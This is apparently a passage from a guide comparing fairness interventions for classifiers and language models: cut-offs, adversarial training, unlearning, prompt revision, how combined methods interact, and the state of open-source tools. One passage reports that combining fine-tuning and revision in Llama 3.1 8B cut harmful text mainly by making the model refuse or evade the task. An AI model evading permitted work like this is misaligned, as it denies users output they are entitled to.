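All their methods started from the same trained networks, so the comparison seems to pass the first check. But adversarial fine-tuning also trains the network further on its task, which may have made its scores more accurate. The researchers could have measured any gain by unprocessing the fine-tuned network, then set cut-offs on its scores to see whether intra-processing still had an advantage.

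The comparison fails the second check because the intra-processing methods could leave a bias of up to 5 points, while equalized odds post-processing aimed for none. A version of post-processing with the same 5-point limit would probably have kept more accuracy, but Cruz and Hardt did not publish their software for it until three years later.

Intra-processing may still be better for images, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. In the later chest X-ray experiments, no method was consistently best. An edited network also usually works without information about a new patient's group, a practical advantage that accuracy comparisons leave out.

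### Different measures, different winners

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight traditional fairness methods with eight that use language models. The table shows results for some of the traditional methods on the Adult dataset, averaged over four types of model and three random splits of the data. Gaps between men and women are in percentage points.

| Method | Stage | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Difference in true positive rates |
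|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | none | 84.9% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Correlation tuning | pre-processing | 84.5% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial training | in-processing | 84.1% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Equalized odds | post-processing | 82.6% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Reject option classification | post-processing | 77.6% | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| MAAT, which combines two models | several | 84.4% | 10.2 | 6.0 |

Adversarial training and reject option classification reduced the selection-rate gap most, and both increased the difference in true positive rates. The two post-processing methods had opposite effects on true positive rates. On this dataset, the measure a method was designed to equalise predicted its results better than its pipeline stage did.

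The results also changed with the data. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants' records, adversarial training widened the selection-rate gap between men and women from 28.4 to 34.8 points. Reject option classification lowered accuracy by 7 points on Adult but did not lower it on COMPAS. A bank therefore needs to test its shortlisted methods on its own records. COMPAS is also a doubtful benchmark. Cruz and Hardt left it out because other researchers had found serious faults in how its data were collected.

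The study doesn't compare the methods at the same level of fairness, so it can't show which stage is best. For example, correlation tuning was almost 2 points more accurate than equalized odds post-processing, but on average it left a larger difference in error rates between groups.

### Language models as classifiers

A bank could instead ask a language model to make the predictions. Li and colleagues tested this by turning each record into a sentence and giving GPT-4o-mini 16 labelled examples in the prompt. The fairness methods selected these examples or changed their labels. Some balanced the examples across groups and labels, one changed labels, and others used a genetic algorithm to search for a good set.

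Across six tasks, the traditional methods averaged about 76% accuracy, compared with 69% for the language model, and their average selection-rate gap was 48% smaller. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. When the researchers repeated the test on Adult with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the traditional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. More capable models have come out since and might do better.

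Earlier studies had reported good results for these prompting methods. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to test sets with equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners. On Adult, the selection-rate gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points in such test sets and 16.2 points in random samples, while the differences in error rates hardly changed.

In the formula from the first section, the selection-rate gap grows with the difference between the groups' shares of high earners. A balanced test set removes that difference, so the gap shrinks even though the model is unchanged. The bank should measure the gap on people who resemble its actual applicants.

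Fine-tuning on all the training data worked better than putting examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on cleaned data, GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B were significantly more accurate than the traditional methods in 9 of their 24 combined comparisons, but significantly fairer in none of 18. Each run cost about $8 and took about an hour. A bank with ordinary tables of records therefore has little reason to switch to a language model for fairness. The study did not cover free-text applications, so an employer that reads them can't use this result as a guide.

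### Instructions, training or revision

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to teach a language model the same five exercises, adapted from ones psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one exercise, the model identifies a stereotype, imagines a person who contradicts it, and adds details about that person.

The first method puts the exercise in the prompt, with or without a worked example. The second fine-tunes an adapter on 500 examples of the exercises and 100 ordinary ones. In the third, the model answers normally, then receives the exercise and a request to revise its answer. These methods correspond roughly to pre-processing, in-training and post-processing in the scheme of Gallegos and colleagues.

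The table shows how much each approach reduced bias on WinoBias, the pronoun test described in the previous section. The figures are in percentage points, and a negative number means bias increased.

| Approach | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Revision | 15.7 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning and revision | 18.7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

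Revision produced nearly all the improvement. Across five bias tests, revision alone and revision with fine-tuning were the top two methods on every model, ahead of eleven earlier methods that the researchers had reimplemented. Accuracy on three reasoning tests stayed about the same. This is encouraging for an employer with a closed model, because revision needs only a second request, but it roughly doubles the waiting time, from 2.7 to 5.5 seconds per answer on the smallest model.

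Adding a worked example to the prompt could overcorrect the model's bias. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, and 50% is neutral. Llama 3.1 8B started at 65%. Instructions alone brought it to 50%, but adding one worked example lowered it to 21%.

The ranking changed when the model wrote open-ended text. Raj and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue sentences about people from different groups, 6,000 times for each method, and used a classifier to classify how the text portrayed them. Instructions reduced the share of negative portrayals from 10.7% to 5.6%, while revision reduced it only to 10.3%. In sentences about occupations, revision raised the share from 0.5% to 7.5%, although positive portrayals also became much more common.

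An employer that uses a model to write assessments should therefore compare instructions and revision on assessments like its own, rather than choose revision based on results from multiple-choice tests.

### From fewer stereotypes to fairer decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues tested whether removing stereotypes from a model before anyone uses it for decisions helps in later applications. They applied fairness-aware concept unlearning, the fine-tuning method described earlier, which balances "men" and "women" in answers to questions about money. They then used the model to classify records from Adult, German Credit and a census employment dataset.

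The effect on stereotypes was large. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the stereotyped answer and its opposite fell from 56 points to 6. Ordinary unlearning, which makes stereotyped answers less likely and their opposites more likely without trying to balance the two, reversed the bias in two smaller models. Gemma 2 went from choosing the stereotyped answer 81% of the time to choosing its opposite every time.

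Unlearning had a much smaller effect on decisions. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to classify the Adult records, unlearning reduced the selection-rate gap from 30.8 to 30.3 points and the equalized odds gap from 30.0 to 28.0. Across three models and three datasets, it improved 23 of 27 fairness results, and the overall improvement was statistically significant. The benefit therefore seems real, but a firm can't assume that a large drop in stereotypes has made its decisions much fairer.

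In this experiment, the researchers chose the version of each classifier with the highest accuracy on the test data, so the reported accuracy is probably too high. The fairness results are more credible because the researchers did not use fairness to make this choice.

### When effects add

An organisation can intervene at several stages at once, and the effects sometimes add up. Arzaghi and colleagues combined unlearning with self-debiasing, which here means asking the model to reconsider its answer. The table shows the gaps between men and women, in percentage points, with Llama as the classifier.

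| Intervention | Employment: selection rate | Employment: equalized odds | German Credit: selection rate | German Credit: equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 27.5 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Unlearning | 4.5 | 26.5 | 11.8 | 24.0 |
| Self-debiasing | 2.1 | 19.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Both | 0.7 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 25.5 |

On the employment data, unlearning alone reduced the equalized odds gap by 1.0 point and self-debiasing alone reduced it by 7.7 points. Using both reduced it by 11.6 points, more than the 8.7-point sum of their separate reductions.

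Another combination had an even stronger effect. The researchers used Llama only to turn each employment record into an embedding, then trained a simple classifier on those embeddings. Unlearning alone lowered the selection-rate gap from 8.4 to 7.1 points. Adding copies of the training records with the sex reversed, without unlearning, lowered it to 8.0. Using both lowered it to 1.4. The other two models showed the same pattern.

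One possible explanation is that sex can influence the classifier both directly and through other parts of the record associated with it. The reversed copies discourage the classifier from using the recorded sex, and unlearning weakens those associations. If either route alone can produce most of the gap, blocking only one does little to reduce it.

The tree experiments from 2013, in which new splits helped only alongside leaf relabelling, fit this idea of complementary steps.

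### When one step undoes another

On German Credit, self-debiasing alone nearly eliminated both fairness gaps, but adding unlearning made them larger than they had been without any intervention. With Phi-3 Mini on the employment data, the equalized odds gap was 31.8 points without intervention, 28.8 with unlearning alone, 33.6 with self-debiasing alone and 44.3 with both. With Gemma on German Credit, using both methods lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 47.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

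The German Credit results call for particular caution because the dataset has only 1,000 records and, as Cruz and Hardt point out, coding faults make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. The Phi-3 result comes from a much larger dataset, so bad data alone does not explain the conflicts between methods.

Interactions can also affect how useful the answers are. Raj and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.5, rate 50 pieces of text for each method, scoring harm from 0 to 6 and refusal or evasion from 0 to 2.

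| Approach, on Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | Refusal or evasion |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Revision | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning and revision | 0.10 | 1.94 |

Neither method alone made the model very evasive. Combining them almost eliminated harm, but mainly by making the model avoid the task. An employer that tested each method separately would have missed this.

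Data cleaning can also affect a new type of model differently. Li and colleagues removed the parts of other columns that are associated with sex. With traditional classifiers on Adult, balanced accuracy hardly changed, from 76.8% to 75.8%. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on data cleaned the same way, balanced accuracy fell from 79.4% to 57.4%, where guessing would score 50%. The selection-rate gap fell to 1.7 points, but the model became much worse at distinguishing high earners from low earners.

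### Measuring the whole system again

The order of the steps matters because later corrections depend on earlier ones. Suppose a bank's model selects 50% of men and 40% of women. The bank closes the gap by lowering the women's cut-off enough to select another 10% of them. It then retrains the model on reweighted records, and the new model selects 47% of men and 45% of women at the original cut-off. If the lower cut-off still adds about 10 points for women, the bank now selects 55% of them, 8 points more than men. It should have recalculated the cut-offs from the new scores.

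Many studies report only the size of a gap, so a reversal like this one can look like a partial success. The bank should also record which group has the higher rate.

A useful test of two interventions compares four versions of the system: the original, each intervention alone, and both together. The organisation should run all four on the same test cases and compare their accuracy and, for a language model, the share of questions each version answers. Three interventions require eight versions. An organisation that can't test all eight can start with the best single intervention and keep a second one only if it improves the complete system.

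### What the available tools offer

Software developers do not seem to have focused on the stage that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) examined 62 fairness tools on GitHub. Thirty could only detect bias, and 32 could also reduce it. Only 32% of all the tools had any code changes in the previous year.

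About half of these active tools offered in-processing methods, slightly more than offered pre-processing. Post-processing was more common among the inactive ones. The review of 341 studies mentioned in the first section also found far more research on in-processing than on post-processing.

This doesn't show that developers are ignoring the evidence. Many may need methods that make decisions without using a person's group, and a post-processing tool may need fewer updates because it is simple. The counts by stage are also rough. For example, Mim and colleagues list Agarwal and colleagues' main method under both pre-processing and in-processing.

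The study also counts what tools offer rather than what organisations use. A recently updated tool may have few users, and a bank may run an old one every day. Mim and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most practitioners may not know about the tools.

Of the 62 tools, 52 supported classification, but only 10 supported language models or other text processing. A firm that works with text is therefore more likely to have to adapt code from a research paper, and will need time to test and maintain it.

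A bank with a classifier needs less software for post-processing, because the same code works with any model that produces scores. If the developers of a post-processing tool abandon it, the bank has only a short piece of code to maintain.
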